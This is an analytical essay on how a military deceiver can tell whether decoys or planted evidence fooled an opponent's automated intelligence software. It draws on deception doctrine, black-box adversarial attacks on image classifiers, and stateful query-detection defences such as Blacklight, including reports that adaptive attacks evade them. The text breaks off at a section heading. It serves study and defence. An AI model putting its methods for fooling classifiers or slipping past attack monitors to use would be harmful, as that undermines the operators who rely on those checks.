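# How a deceiver can tell whether it has fooled automated intelligence analysis

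## What does a deceiver need to find out?

Military deception means showing an opponent false evidence so that the opponent acts on a wrong picture of the situation. This evidence used to go only to people, such as scouts, photo interpreters, staff officers and generals. Governments now also pass what they collect through software that labels, sorts and combines it, sometimes before any analyst looks. A deceiver must therefore fool the software as well, but it usually cannot see what the software did with the evidence, so it has to work out from other signs whether the deception succeeded.

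In 2026 Russian forces began painting zebra stripes on trucks in the occupied parts of Ukraine. Ukrainian drones were then hunting supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, and one model, the American-made Hornet, reportedly has software that can flag an object for a human operator to select. The experts in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* thought the stripes were meant to confuse the software. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said the paint makes a truck look unlike the pictures used to train the classifier, the program that assigns a label to an image. A person can still easily recognise the truck. The experts gave reasons why the stripes might work, but no measurements. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told the broadcaster that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and the Ukrainians keep adapting, but would not discuss specifics. Pictures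 later appeared of a truck with swirls instead of stripes, which may mean that the stripes had failed or that the Russians were guessing.

An *analytic pipeline* is the chain from sensors and documents through software and human analysts to a decision-maker. In the truck example, it consists of a camera, a classifier and a drone operator. The *deceiver* is the side that plants false evidence, and the *target* is the side whose analysis it hopes to mislead. If Russian engineers had a copy of the Ukrainian classifier, they could show it a thousand painted trucks and note which ones it missed. Each test would be a *black-box query*, an input given to a model with hidden workings to see its output. Much research on fooling AI models relies on such queries. A *feedback channel* is any route by which the deceiver learns how the target received the deception. A query is one such channel, and a burnt-out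 truck is another, though a much worse one.

The software that states use for intelligence analysis takes in far more information than a drone's classifier, which makes one narrow judgement in seconds. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026), an article for the security site Lawfare, describes the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for tasks including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision-support systems. These systems draw on satellites and other sensors, intercepted signals and reports from human sources. Because they generally work better with more data, their owners have a reason to add commercial and public material too. In one case Probasco describes, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both secret and public data led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying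 nuclear components to Iran. Her example is about combining sources, not enemy deception, but it shows that an AI system's error can bring a military close to acting on it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, says that researchers understand commanders' decision-support tools fairly well but have paid little attention to how disrupting them affects strategic stability.

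An outsider has no account on a system like Maven. It can affect the input only by leaving something for a sensor to detect or a collector to copy, including from public sources. It can't see the output, which goes to screens inside a headquarters, and it doesn't know what other evidence the software combined with its own. Commercial AI models are a partial exception because anyone can buy access to them. Iran, for example, has reportedly used such models to find and target American bases. A deceiver trying to fool Iran could buy access too, but its copy would lack Iran's data and instructions, so it would only be studying a similar system.

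### See, think, do

American doctrine divides a deception into stages, which is useful because each stage can fail separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* (2017) defines military deception as actions that deliberately mislead an adversary's decision-makers, causing them to do, or not do, something that helps the deceiver's mission. Planners work through three stages, called *see*, *think* and *do*: whether the target observes the deceptive event, whether it concludes that the observation is valid, and what action it then takes or refrains from taking.

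A deception succeeds only if it influences what the target does as well as what it believes. In the manual's running example, the planner wants to keep an enemy armoured reserve out of reach of the main attack for the first 36 hours. If the enemy general believes the whole false story but moves the reserve anyway, the plan has failed. According to *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA by Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), a deceiver wants first to condition the target's beliefs, then to influence its actions, and finally to benefit from those actions. They object that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first of these.

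They also explain why deceptions tend to succeed only partly. Some deceptions mislead the target by building up one wrong alternative until the target commits its forces to it. Others only increase ambiguity, so that the target has to spread its forces or postpone a choice. A deception meant to mislead often creates only ambiguity when the target hesitates. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies ran a deception called Fortitude South to make the Germans expect the main invasion at the Pas de Calais. Most German generals did expect it there and concentrated forces accordingly, but they also kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues place the result about three-quarters of the way from confusion to conviction. An Allied officer who saw only the troop positions would have seen that the Germans were hedging, and would have had to judge how much of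 that was due to the deception.

In the joint doctrine, the target is a person with the authority to act, and the intelligence system that collects the evidence is normally just the route to that person. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) widens the target to include the automated chain that senses and classifies. Maurin proposes the effect on classifiers but does not report observing it, and he founded a decoy company, so this is a hypothesis from an interested party. The doctrine has a similar category, "deception in support of operations security", which gives a foreign intelligence service false or confusing indicators to spoil its analysis, without seeking a particular enemy action. Planting evidence for an analytic model fits that description fairly well. The deceiver can also expect to learn least in this case, because success does not require the enemy to move its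 reserves or hold them in place.

### Conduits and filters

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the path from the false evidence to the decision-maker a *conduit*. It consists of a sensor that registers a signature, a means of transmission, any nodes along the way, and final delivery. Even good false evidence deceives nobody if no working conduit can pick it up.

A simple conduit contains nothing that could change the evidence. The manual gives the example of a news camera and a cable television feed that plays in the decision-maker's residence. A complex conduit contains at least one *filter*, a node that aggregates, synthesises or biases what passes through it, such as an intelligence officer who condenses six reports into one paragraph. A filter may alter the content, add context or change the time of arrival.

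An analytic model also aggregates information when it merges several sightings into one track, and synthesises it when it produces a summary. Its training data give it biases that its owners may not know about. It can also drop an item, for example because a score falls below a threshold. From outside, this looks the same as if the sensor had been pointing the other way. The Department of the Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) already lists automated support, alongside human reasoning, among the things a planner should learn about how an enemy staff analyses a situation.

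The model is seldom the only filter, though. Somebody chose where to point the satellite. After the software labels the image, an analyst may check the label, another may write it into an estimate, and an adviser may mention it at the morning briefing. Even if paint or a forgery fools the model, any of these people can defeat the deception. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also advise planners that whenever a node sends its output to more than one receiver, they should treat each branch as a separate conduit with its own timing. This matters more with shared software than it did with couriers. The same model output might reach a targeting cell in minutes and a national estimate in weeks or not at all.

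A system that draws on many sources gives a deceiver more ways to introduce a falsehood, but it also holds more evidence against it. Probasco stresses that the more data a system holds, the more useful it is and the more places there are to corrupt it. Deception planners have long had the opposite worry, which they call Jones' dilemma, after the British scientific intelligence expert R. V. Jones. The more channels a target has for checking the real situation, the harder it is to deceive, unless the deceiver manages to feed several of them at once. The outcome depends on how the software weighs the falsehood against the contrary evidence, which the deceiver cannot inspect.

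The joint manual calls for a worksheet on every conduit. The worksheet records the sensor and its weaknesses, the filters and their probable effect, and the average time from sensor to decision-maker, with separate figures for routine and urgent reports. It also records where friendly intelligence could monitor the data along the way, so the planner works out how to get feedback before placing the first decoy. The timing entry also matters for feedback, because a deceiver who does not know when its evidence should have arrived cannot tell which later events might be responses to it.

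### Measuring delivery and measuring effect

This doctrine divides assessment into two parts. *Measures of performance* cover "see", meaning whether the friendly unit showed the indicator at the right time and place, and whether the enemy's conduit picked it up and carried it to the decision-maker. *Measures of effectiveness* cover "think" and "do", meaning what the enemy concluded and whether that conclusion is leading toward the action the planner wants. In most military work, measures of performance concern only whether one's own side carried out its orders, but in deception they also depend on the enemy's collection and reporting working properly.

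Delivery and effect are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that filters make delivery hard to verify, because any prediction of how a filter will combine one item with others is subjective at best. They add that the appearance of an expected effect may sometimes be the only confirmation that the evidence got through. In that case, the planner can learn very little from a missing effect, because the decoy may have gone unseen, the software may have discarded it, or the general may have believed it and done nothing.

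The manual suggests inferring the enemy's state of mind from what the decision-maker is known to have said, in public or otherwise, and from the flow of related activity, such as whether the armoured reserve digs in or rehearses a move. Both appear only after every filter in the pipeline has acted. A general's remark that he expects an attack in the north could come from the planted evidence, from other reports in the same machine summary, or from what he already thought last month.

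That last possibility is serious because of Magruder's principle, another piece of deception lore: it is easier to maintain a target's existing belief than to persuade it of a new one. Good planners therefore prefer deceptions that reinforce existing beliefs, but these leave little trace. The Department of the Army insists that staff record a baseline before they start, since without one they cannot say what changed. If a deception is meant to keep a belief unchanged, success looks the same as the baseline, and so does a deception that nobody noticed.

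The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn in the joint manual that unless intelligence staff help to build workable measures into a deception plan, its success or failure may stay unknown until the enemy's action or inaction is turned against friendly forces, with initiative or lives lost as a result. Part of their remedy is to avoid objectives that would not be accompanied by a progressive, observable enemy response. This is sensible advice for a commander, but it means that doctrine offers the least help with deceptions whose effects are hardest to observe, which often include planting false evidence for an analytic model.

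The 2019 Army manual repeats most of this and adds a distinction between two kinds of feedback. *Conduit feedback* is evidence that the conduits receive, process and transmit elements of the deception. *Target feedback* is evidence that the target is acting, or preparing to act, on it. The manual therefore separates feedback on delivery from feedback on the result, but it treats the result as action and has no separate category for feedback on belief. Belief reappears a few paragraphs later, when the manual borrows the joint scheme and places "think" and "do" together under effectiveness. The manual's labels are also slightly inconsistent, because it files conduit feedback under measures of effectiveness just after putting everything up to delivery under measures of performance.

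The word "process" in the Army's definition matters when the pipeline includes software. A model that labels a decoy as a tank has processed the evidence, so the Army would class that label as conduit feedback, which is about how information moves through the channel. For the deceiver, a large part of the deception has already succeeded at that point, because the model has mistaken the decoy for a tank.

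### The maxim on feedback

Treating feedback as a principle of deception goes back to CIA-funded work. In the late 1970s the agency's Office of Research and Development lacked expertise on deception and hired consultants. A history on the CIA's website singles out one of the resulting studies for its ten maxims. The Army manual credits *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* (1980) for its own list. Under the Army's version of Maxim 8, which covers feedback, planners must develop indicators of whether the enemy has adopted, rejected or countered the deception, so that the commander can continue, adjust or stop. Daniel and colleagues, writing for the same CIA office in the same year, also named feedback as a key element of successful deception.

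The Department of the Army illustrates the maxim with Ultra, the Allied intelligence from decrypted German and other Axis messages in the Second World War. The Allies knew through Ultra that German troops remained in Norway, and they concluded that their deception, which included a false threat to invade there, had succeeded.

This is good but narrow support for the maxim. The Allies were reading the enemy's own messages, which is about as close as any deceiver has come to looking directly inside the pipeline, and they also had British-run double agents. Even so, the manual reports only that they knew where the troops were. Troops may stay in Norway because a commander fears an invasion, because he wants to hold Norway, or because there are too few ships to move them. Daniel and colleagues think the false threats contributed to Hitler's keeping forces there that he needed more in France.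 "Contributed" is the right strength of claim, but they made it as historians, with time that a deceiver would not have during an operation.

### Arrival, acceptance, decision

A deceiver who faces software must distinguish three questions that the doctrine partly conflates. The first is whether the evidence *arrived* in a form the software could process. The second is whether the model *accepted* it, meaning only that the model's output presents the evidence as genuine, for example by labelling the decoy a tank or repeating the forged claim in a summary. The third is whether the *decision* changed, so that someone with authority did something they would not otherwise have done.

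A black-box query would show only whether the model accepts the false input, not whether a satellite passes over at the right hour or whether the general reads the summary. Observing a decision, however, does not show what the model did. In late 2025 Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, put a fabricated news video into a NATO planning experiment. By the company's own account, in Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, experienced planners repeatedly ignored accurate reports in favour of the video and ordered military action against a fictional region. The planners seem to have watched the video themselves, so it could have influenced their decision without any analytic software accepting it. The people running the experiment could watch the planners work, but an enemy would have seen only the attack.

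The Chinese ship is the reverse case. The software's output persuaded analysts, but the boarding did not happen. If an enemy had planted that evidence, it would have fooled both the software and the analysts, but the enemy might well have judged the operation a failure because no boarding followed.

The painters of the striped trucks also cannot tell from a truck's fate whether the paint fooled the classifier. If a truck survives the week, a drone's classifier may have missed it, an operator may have seen the stripes and preferred another target, or no drone may have encountered it. Even when a truck is destroyed, the paint may have fooled the classifier but not the operator.

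## What does a query reveal?

If the painters of the striped trucks could query the Ukrainian classifier, how much they learned from each query would depend on what it returned. Some models return a *score* for every label, a number for how well the picture fits "truck", "bus" and so on. Others return only the highest-scoring label. An attack that uses the scores is *score-based*, and one that uses only the returned label is *label-only* (also called "hard-label" or "decision-based").

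Most of the evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers, in which the attacker looks for an *adversarial example*, a picture altered so slightly that a person would still name it correctly but the model gets it wrong. These experiments are a reasonable standard for judging what a deceiver can learn from leaks, intercepts and troop movements, because nobody has measured more carefully how an attacker learns to fool a model from its answers. The comparison is imperfect, since zebra stripes are not a subtle change and much of what an intelligence service reads is not pictures.

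### Scores and labels

Suppose the classifier gives an unpainted truck 0.91 for "truck" and 0.05 for its second choice, "bus". With one stripe added, the figures are 0.88 and 0.07. The label is the same, but the gap has shrunk from 0.86 to 0.81, so the painters keep the stripe. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers, calls this gap the margin:

margin = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

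The attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero. Until then, the attacker only needs to know whether each change reduced the margin. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that works with only this feedback. It tries small random changes and keeps the ones that lower the probability of the correct label, without any knowledge of the model's internals.

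In the label-only case, the painters see "truck" both before and after the stripe. They learn whether the margin is above or below zero, but not its size. The *decision boundary* is the line between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that the label typically changes only at or near this boundary, so a label-only attack has to search that narrow region. Further away, a hundred paint schemes may all come back as "truck", and the painters can't tell which ones are promising.

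Repeated queries recover some of the information missing when a model returns only labels. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues added random noise to copies of a picture and used the resulting labels to estimate how robustly the model assigned the label they wanted. If 80 of 100 noisy copies get that label, the picture is probably further inside the region of pictures with that label than one where only 20 do. The share of copies that get the label is a rough substitute for a score, but measuring it takes many queries instead of one.

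### How many queries an attack takes

Ilyas and colleagues set out to improve on attacks that needed millions of queries to fool a model trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Their attack, which used the model's scores, needed a hundred to a thousand times fewer. They then tested attacks on one model, InceptionV3, while restricting its answers step by step. The attacks were *targeted*, meaning that they had to make the model give one particular wrong label, and they could change no pixel by more than 5% of its range. Removing the scores raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold.

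Better methods have since narrowed that gap. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran several targeted attacks on another ImageNet model as a baseline for testing a defence. A newer label-only attack, HopSkipJump, needed about four times as many queries as the fastest score-based attack, ECO. The comparison is not exact, because HopSkipJump limits the overall change to the image and ECO limits the change to any one pixel.

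| Experiment (all targeted, ImageNet) | Answer returned | Limit on the search | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, InceptionV3 | All scores | 1 million queries | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Same model | Top label and its score | High cap | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Same model | Label only | High cap | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Guo and colleagues | All scores | 30,000 steps | 100% | 7,038 |
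| Li and colleagues, ResNet152, ECO | All scores | 100,000 queries | At least half | 3,066 |
| Same model, HopSkipJump | Label only | 100,000 queries | At least half | 12,625 |

*Untargeted* attacks, where any wrong label will do, need fewer queries than targeted ones. Two untargeted versions of the attack by Guo and colleagues had medians of 944 and 582 queries. Camouflage is usually an untargeted problem, since it works if the drone's classifier labels a truck as anything else. A decoy is a targeted problem because the classifier has to label an inflatable tank as a tank.

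Real objects also have to fool the model from more than one angle. In an earlier preprint, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made pictures that kept their false label when rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. Even with access to the model's scores and twice the usual allowance for changing each pixel, they needed an average of 3.78 million queries per picture. They made only ten, and rotating a photograph is a much simpler test than flying a drone around a truck in changing light. Testing a painted truck this way could therefore take more queries, though later methods would presumably reduce the number.

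Those results date from 2017 to 2020. By the end of that period, score-based attacks, the easiest case, already needed very few queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending against them, reports that the strongest need only dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. One of its examples, the Square Attack, dates from 2020. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give a higher figure for label-only attacks, often up to tens of thousands of queries.

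Harder tasks still take more queries. *STROKE* (2026) alters only about 1% or 2% of the picture, which is closer to putting a patch on a vehicle than to spreading faint noise over the whole image. When the model returns scores, the attack reaches high success rates against ResNet-50, an ImageNet model, within a few thousand queries.

Label-only attacks are still improving. Xu and colleagues claim better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, identify attacks limited to fewer than 100 queries as the difficult case. They report that their method beats earlier label-only attacks, including on commercial services, especially when queries are scarce. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion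 Model* (2026) compares attacks at 360 or 720 queries per picture. Researchers have an incentive to test their own methods in favorable settings, but a few hundred queries would have seemed far too few for most of the attacks in the table. Still, the painters could expect to get far fewer than even a few dozen answers about one truck from the roadside.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether owners can protect themselves simply by withholding scores. Lee and colleagues think a defender can easily weaken score-based attacks by withholding or blurring the scores, whereas *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls these attacks generally stronger than label-only ones and harder to defend against. Blurring scores is easy, but doing so without making them less useful to legitimate users is probably harder. The label-only results suggest that removing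 scores altogether slows an attacker without stopping it.

### Which figures can be compared?

Query counts from different papers may not be comparable, so setting the lowest count from one against the highest from another doesn't show that a score reveals as much as ten thousand labels. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 attacks and found that papers often compare methods that make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and what the model returns. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and models trained to resist adversarial examples are harder to fool than ordinary ones. Nearly every method succeeds in an easy setting, so results from one are little help in predicting which methods would work in a hard one.

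In their own comparison, every method had the same limit of 10,000 queries for a targeted attack. The best label-only method succeeded 20% of the time, while methods with full scores almost always succeeded. This is a better guide to how much scores help an attacker than a ratio between two papers written eight years apart, but it is three years old, and the label-only success rate has probably risen since.

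Suya and colleagues also found that extra information doesn't automatically help an attacker. They adapted a strong score-based attack to a model that returned the top label and its score. For most of the range they tested, it did worse than an attack that used only the label. They think a better method could use the score, but nobody had designed one. A leaked confidence rating could likewise be of no help to a deceiver that has no way of using it to improve a decoy.

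The reported number of queries also depends on the choice of average. The 2017 preprint by Ilyas and colleagues gives a mean of 24,780 queries for ImageNet, while the 2018 paper gives a median of 11,550 for what appears to be the same experiment, with the same 99.2% success rate. A few images take a very large number of queries and pull the mean up, which is why Guo and colleagues prefer the median. A deceiver hiding one particular truck should perhaps care more about these hard cases than about the median. Some figures are also second-hand. *STROKE* warns that part of its comparison takes rival results from an earlier paper and that these are not fully matched reruns.

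Figures can therefore be compared safely only if they share a model, a task, a limit on the change, a query budget and a kind of average. In such comparisons, having scores is a large advantage, though its size depends on the method and has changed over time.

### What makes a query useful?

Suya and colleagues divide attackers into those with interactive access to the model and those without it. Their example of the second kind is someone who writes malware to get past a victim's detection software but cannot query it. They call this the most challenging setting because the attacker cannot learn from the model's feedback.

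A deceiver facing an intelligence service doesn't quite fit either description, because it can't submit a test picture but may see a brigade move or read a leaked assessment a month later. Separating the properties that make a query informative helps show how close such a signal comes to one.

| Property | What a query offers | Test for another channel |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The answer arrives before the next attempt | Does the signal arrive while the deceiver can still change something? |
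| Known input | The attacker knows exactly which input produced the answer | Can the deceiver tie the signal to one piece of planted evidence? |
| Model alone | The answer comes straight from the model | Could analysts, commanders or other sources have produced the same signal? |
| Repeatable | The attacker can submit the same input again, or a slightly different one | Can the deceiver try again under similar conditions? |
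| Control | The attacker can submit the unaltered input too | Does the deceiver know what would have happened without the false evidence? |

Speed matters because each round of queries in these attacks depends on the answers to the previous round. At one answer a day, the 582 queries in the lowest median from Guo and colleagues would take more than a year and a half, and the 11,550 in the score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues would take almost 32 years. An attacker can send some queries together, so the real delay might be shorter, but no general would keep his armoured reserve in place long enough for the deceiver to finish.

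The control is the easiest property to overlook. The fall from 0.91 to 0.88 can be attributed to the stripe only because the two pictures are otherwise identical. The painters can't send the same truck down the same road at the same moment both with and without the stripe. At best they can send many trucks of each kind and compare the losses, but any difference might be due to safer routes for the striped ones.

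In the experiments, the attacker also knows the input exactly, because it supplies the file that the model reads. A deceiver using a decoy knows what it built but not what the satellite recorded, which depends on cloud, angle and shadow. Two images of the same decoy may be quite different inputs, so showing the decoy again may not repeat the query.

A query reveals the model's output alone. When a classifier returns "truck", no analyst has corrected that label and no other report has contributed to it.

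### The cost of asking

Queries cost little by a state's standards. Ilyas and colleagues report that one commercial image service charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018, beyond a free allowance. At that rate, their median score-based attack would cost under $30 per picture and their label-only attack about $6,500. Exposure is a bigger problem for a deceiver, because the model's owner sees every query and a long run of nearly identical truck pictures would look odd.

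*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting the process of making an adversarial example rather than the finished example. A defence of this kind keeps a record of past queries and compares each new one with them. Blacklight, by Li and colleagues, made this comparison fast enough to run against a long history. It first rounds off the pixel values, so that tiny alterations disappear. It then cuts the picture into short overlapping strings of pixels, converts each string into a code that an outsider cannot reverse, and keeps 50 of the codes as a fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier picture, the system flags the query as part of an attack. Switching accounts doesn't help the attacker, because the comparison covers everyone's queries.

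Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image-recognition tasks. It detected every attack, generally within two to seven queries, though the slow-moving Boundary Attack took between 19 and 48. When it refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts, and false alarms stayed below 0.1%. The earlier defence by Chen and colleagues did much worse in the same comparison. On CIFAR-10 it caught less than 2% of individual attack queries, and persistent attackers still succeeded at least 78% of the time.

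In another experiment, the attacker stopped at each refusal and resumed after the system had cleared its memory. With a daily reset, the fastest attack took an average of 1,092 days, or about three years. This shows how much slow feedback can delay an attack that would otherwise need about a thousand queries.

A defender who detects an attacker could send misleading answers instead of refusing to answer. Li and colleagues considered this but decided against it, because it takes more computation and the defender must avoid giving away a correct answer by mistake. Even so, an attacker who has been noticed can't assume that the answers are still honest.

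Blacklight is weaker against an attacker who sends very few queries. When its designers thinned the recorded attacks to ten queries each, Blacklight still caught nearly all runs of three attacks, but only 48% for the Boundary Attack and 31% for the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues. These were simulations, and no known attack of that kind worked with so few queries at the time. A deceiver who sent only a handful of probes might escape notice, but would also learn very little.

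Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later reported, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, that adapting attacks raised their success rate against Blacklight and three similar defences from almost 0% to almost 100%. Liu and colleagues say that Blacklight detected none of their label-only attacks. The original figures are therefore good evidence that Blacklight stops attackers who ignore it, but not that it would stop a capable state that expects it.

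*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries sometimes resemble each other, which produces false alarms when a defence compares them one pair at a time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the threshold that all these systems depend on, above which a query's similarity to a stored one triggers a refusal or a ban. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also more harmless users.

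False alarms caused by similar-looking queries would be a particular nuisance in a military system. Lee and colleagues give the example of stills from a surveillance camera, which look alike because the camera keeps filming the same scene. Images from a drone circling a supply depot would presumably look alike too. They therefore add a second check on how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each picture based on the classifier's last answer, whereas a camera's frames don't depend on it. With this check they detected up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms in at most 6% of cases, compared with 42% for a rival system. Even a 6% rate would produce many false alarms on a busy video feed.

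## What does the target's behaviour reveal?

A deceiver who cannot query the target's software can still watch what the target does. The target may move its forces or hold them back, send sensors or patrols for a second look, or fire weapons at false targets. Each reaction is a *diagnostic signal* if it is more likely when the deception has worked than when it has failed. If a tank regiment refuels every Friday, the deceiver learns nothing from seeing it refuel this Friday.

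These signals usually take much longer to arrive than the answer to a query. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to allow time for displaying the false evidence, for the enemy's conduits to collect, analyse and report it, for the enemy commander to react, and for friendly intelligence to detect the reaction. The last delay is easy to overlook. If an enemy reserve moves in response at midnight under thick cloud, the deceiver may not know until the next clear morning.

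### Forces moved or held back

In the joint manual's example, the final test of the deception is where the armoured reserve is during the first 36 hours of the main attack, but by then it is too late to change the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore suggest watching four kinds of activity beforehand, where either an increase or a decrease could be informative. They don't list innocent explanations for such changes, but a few are easy to think of.

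| Activity | Change that fits a successful deception | Change that suggests the reserve may move | What else could cause a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing defensive positions | More digging, which implies a period of staying put | Less digging | Fear of air attack, or a standing order to dig in at every halt |
| Collecting intelligence near the real line of attack | Less | More, at the expense of other sectors | Weather, broken sensors, or a crisis elsewhere |
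| Scouting routes toward the deceiver's sector | Less | More | A contingency plan that nobody expects to use |
| Battle drills and rehearsed moves | Fewer | More | The training timetable, or a shortage of fuel |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff pose some of these as questions. They ask whether extra collection near the main attack means that the enemy is "telegraphing" an interest, and whether scouting a route is part of a *branch plan*, one prepared in case circumstances change. Officers who inspect a road may be about to use it, or they may only be taking precautions.

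Several signs together are better evidence than one. If the reserve digs in, stops rehearsing and sends no scouts to check the roads, it probably expects to stay. But a fuel shortage would explain the lack of both rehearsals and scouts, so the deceiver shouldn't count those as independent signs.

An actual move is easier to see than a change in habits, though it may take hours or days and can also have several causes. In September 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove and the heights around it in an operation called Vivaldi. Its commander, Andriy Biletsky, called deception a key factor, and Maurin writes that a special unit of the corps created a false picture of the battlefield. But the corps had also struck Russian jamming systems and drone pilots, and its deputy commander credited electronic warfare with helping to disrupt about 20,000 Russian drones. If Russian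 troops then responded slowly or in the wrong place, they may have believed the feints, or they may have been unable to see. Biletsky was in a good position to know what his own side did, but the victory is weak evidence that deception, or any other single factor, caused it.

Inaction is harder to interpret than movement. Before the coalition's ground attack on Iraqi forces in 1991, its planners wanted Saddam Hussein to keep his most prestigious troops where they were. He already expected a direct assault on Kuwait, so they set out to confirm that belief. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a massive feint toward Kuwait's southeast coast that January, with fake radio traffic, inflatable decoys and rehearsed landings. A coalition analyst who found the troops still in place a few weeks later would have been unable to tell from their positions whether Iraqi intelligence had recorded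 every decoy or missed them all, or whether the troops had stayed put because moving columns are easy to bomb.

NATO had a similar difficulty during its 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. General Wesley Clark, the alliance's commander in Europe, later said that the bombing had kept Yugoslav heavy equipment "in hiding, under wraps, ineffective". *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, points out that Yugoslav ground forces in Kosovo more than tripled during the fighting and faced no serious opponent on land. Some of the tanks that NATO thought it was pinning down may have had little reason to move.

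Inaction is stronger evidence that a deception has worked when the target has good reason to move and can do so. In the example of the armoured reserve, this is the case once the main attack begins. A general who had seen through the deception would probably send the tanks, so every hour they stay is fairly good evidence that he has not. This evidence can still help planners decide whether to keep the deception going, as the Allies did while German forces stayed at the Pas de Calais, but it comes too late to help them plan the attack.

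Decoys meant to scare an enemy away have the same drawback. In November 2026 Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported that Russian forces had begun placing dummy air-defence teams along roads in occupied territory. The Russians can check the dummies for damage if they are meant to draw fire. But if they are meant to keep Ukrainian drones away from the road, success would look like an absence of drones, which could equally be due to bad weather or a drone shortage.

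### Collection redirected for a second look

A target often checks a report before it commits forces or weapons, so redirected collection can be an early signal. If a drone leaves its usual route to circle a decoy, earlier evidence has probably reached the target, and a person or program has flagged it for checking. The signal may come within minutes if a drone is already nearby, or after days if the target has to wait for a satellite. A satellite's routine weekly pass is not a signal, because it would have photographed the decoy anyway.

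A second look at a decoy is weak evidence that the target accepts the deception, because an analyst who is convinced has less need of another picture than one who has doubts. The deceiver can also watch where the sensors go next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that an enemy who recognises a deception may turn its intelligence collection and combat power on the real forces. If the drones leave the decoy and gather over the real brigade, this suggests that the target has recognised the deception, although the drones may have found the brigade by chance.

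The best account of a recent second look is in Maurin's article in War on the Rocks. On the night of 5 January 2025, he was on his first mission in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. His side's soldiers were due to occupy a trench called Homar, at nearby Kotlyne, the next day. The people in the command post didn't know whether the Russians had already taken the trench, but they knew the Russians were listening to their radio. As instructed, Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command centre for help. Two minutes later, a thermal camera on a drone hovering above the trench showed two white figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person. All three began patrolling and checking the trench.

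Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the two soldiers holding the trench, apparently with a prisoner, to verify it. He thought the call served as reconnaissance, made the enemy reveal its situation, and drew attention away from his side's real objective. He says his side used the same method in later fighting, pretending to hold some ground while evacuating survivors from elsewhere.

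These conclusions don't all depend on the same evidence. The camera showed directly that there were people in the trench, and if they were Russians, the trench was in Russian hands, whatever had brought them outside. We can only infer from the timing that the call brought them out. Two minutes leaves little room for coincidence, but the inference would be weaker if the soldiers patrolled every half-hour anyway. They also had their own reasons to be watchful. According to another War on the Rocks article about the fighting there, the Russians had known the trench's location in advance.

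It is less clear whether the Russians believed the call. People also check reports they doubt, and these soldiers had unusually good reason to doubt this one, because they were occupying the trench Maurin claimed to be calling from. Sending a patrol made sense whether they suspected a trick or feared that a Ukrainian was hiding at the other end of the trench.

In some ways the call was close to a query. Maurin knew exactly what he had sent, was already watching where a response would appear, and got the answer while he could still use it. But the answer came from people, and Maurin notes that classifiers' decisions "are not publicly observable". He hypothesises that a new decoy might fool a classifier briefly, until the enemy retrains it on confirmed examples, or might at least use up some of its capacity before it rejects the decoy. The story of the call also rests on his own account, and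 he has an interest in it through his decoy company, Fog Defence.

A second look can also endanger the deceiver. *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express, December 2026) describes Russian dummy weapons left in plain view near real equipment that was much better hidden. A Ukrainian drone circling there would show the Russians that the dummy had attracted attention, but it would also bring a camera close to the equipment they were trying to hide. From the ground, they would have trouble telling whether the operator had been fooled or was searching the area because the dummy was too obvious. The operator could even circle on purpose to mislead the Russians.

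### Weapons spent on decoys

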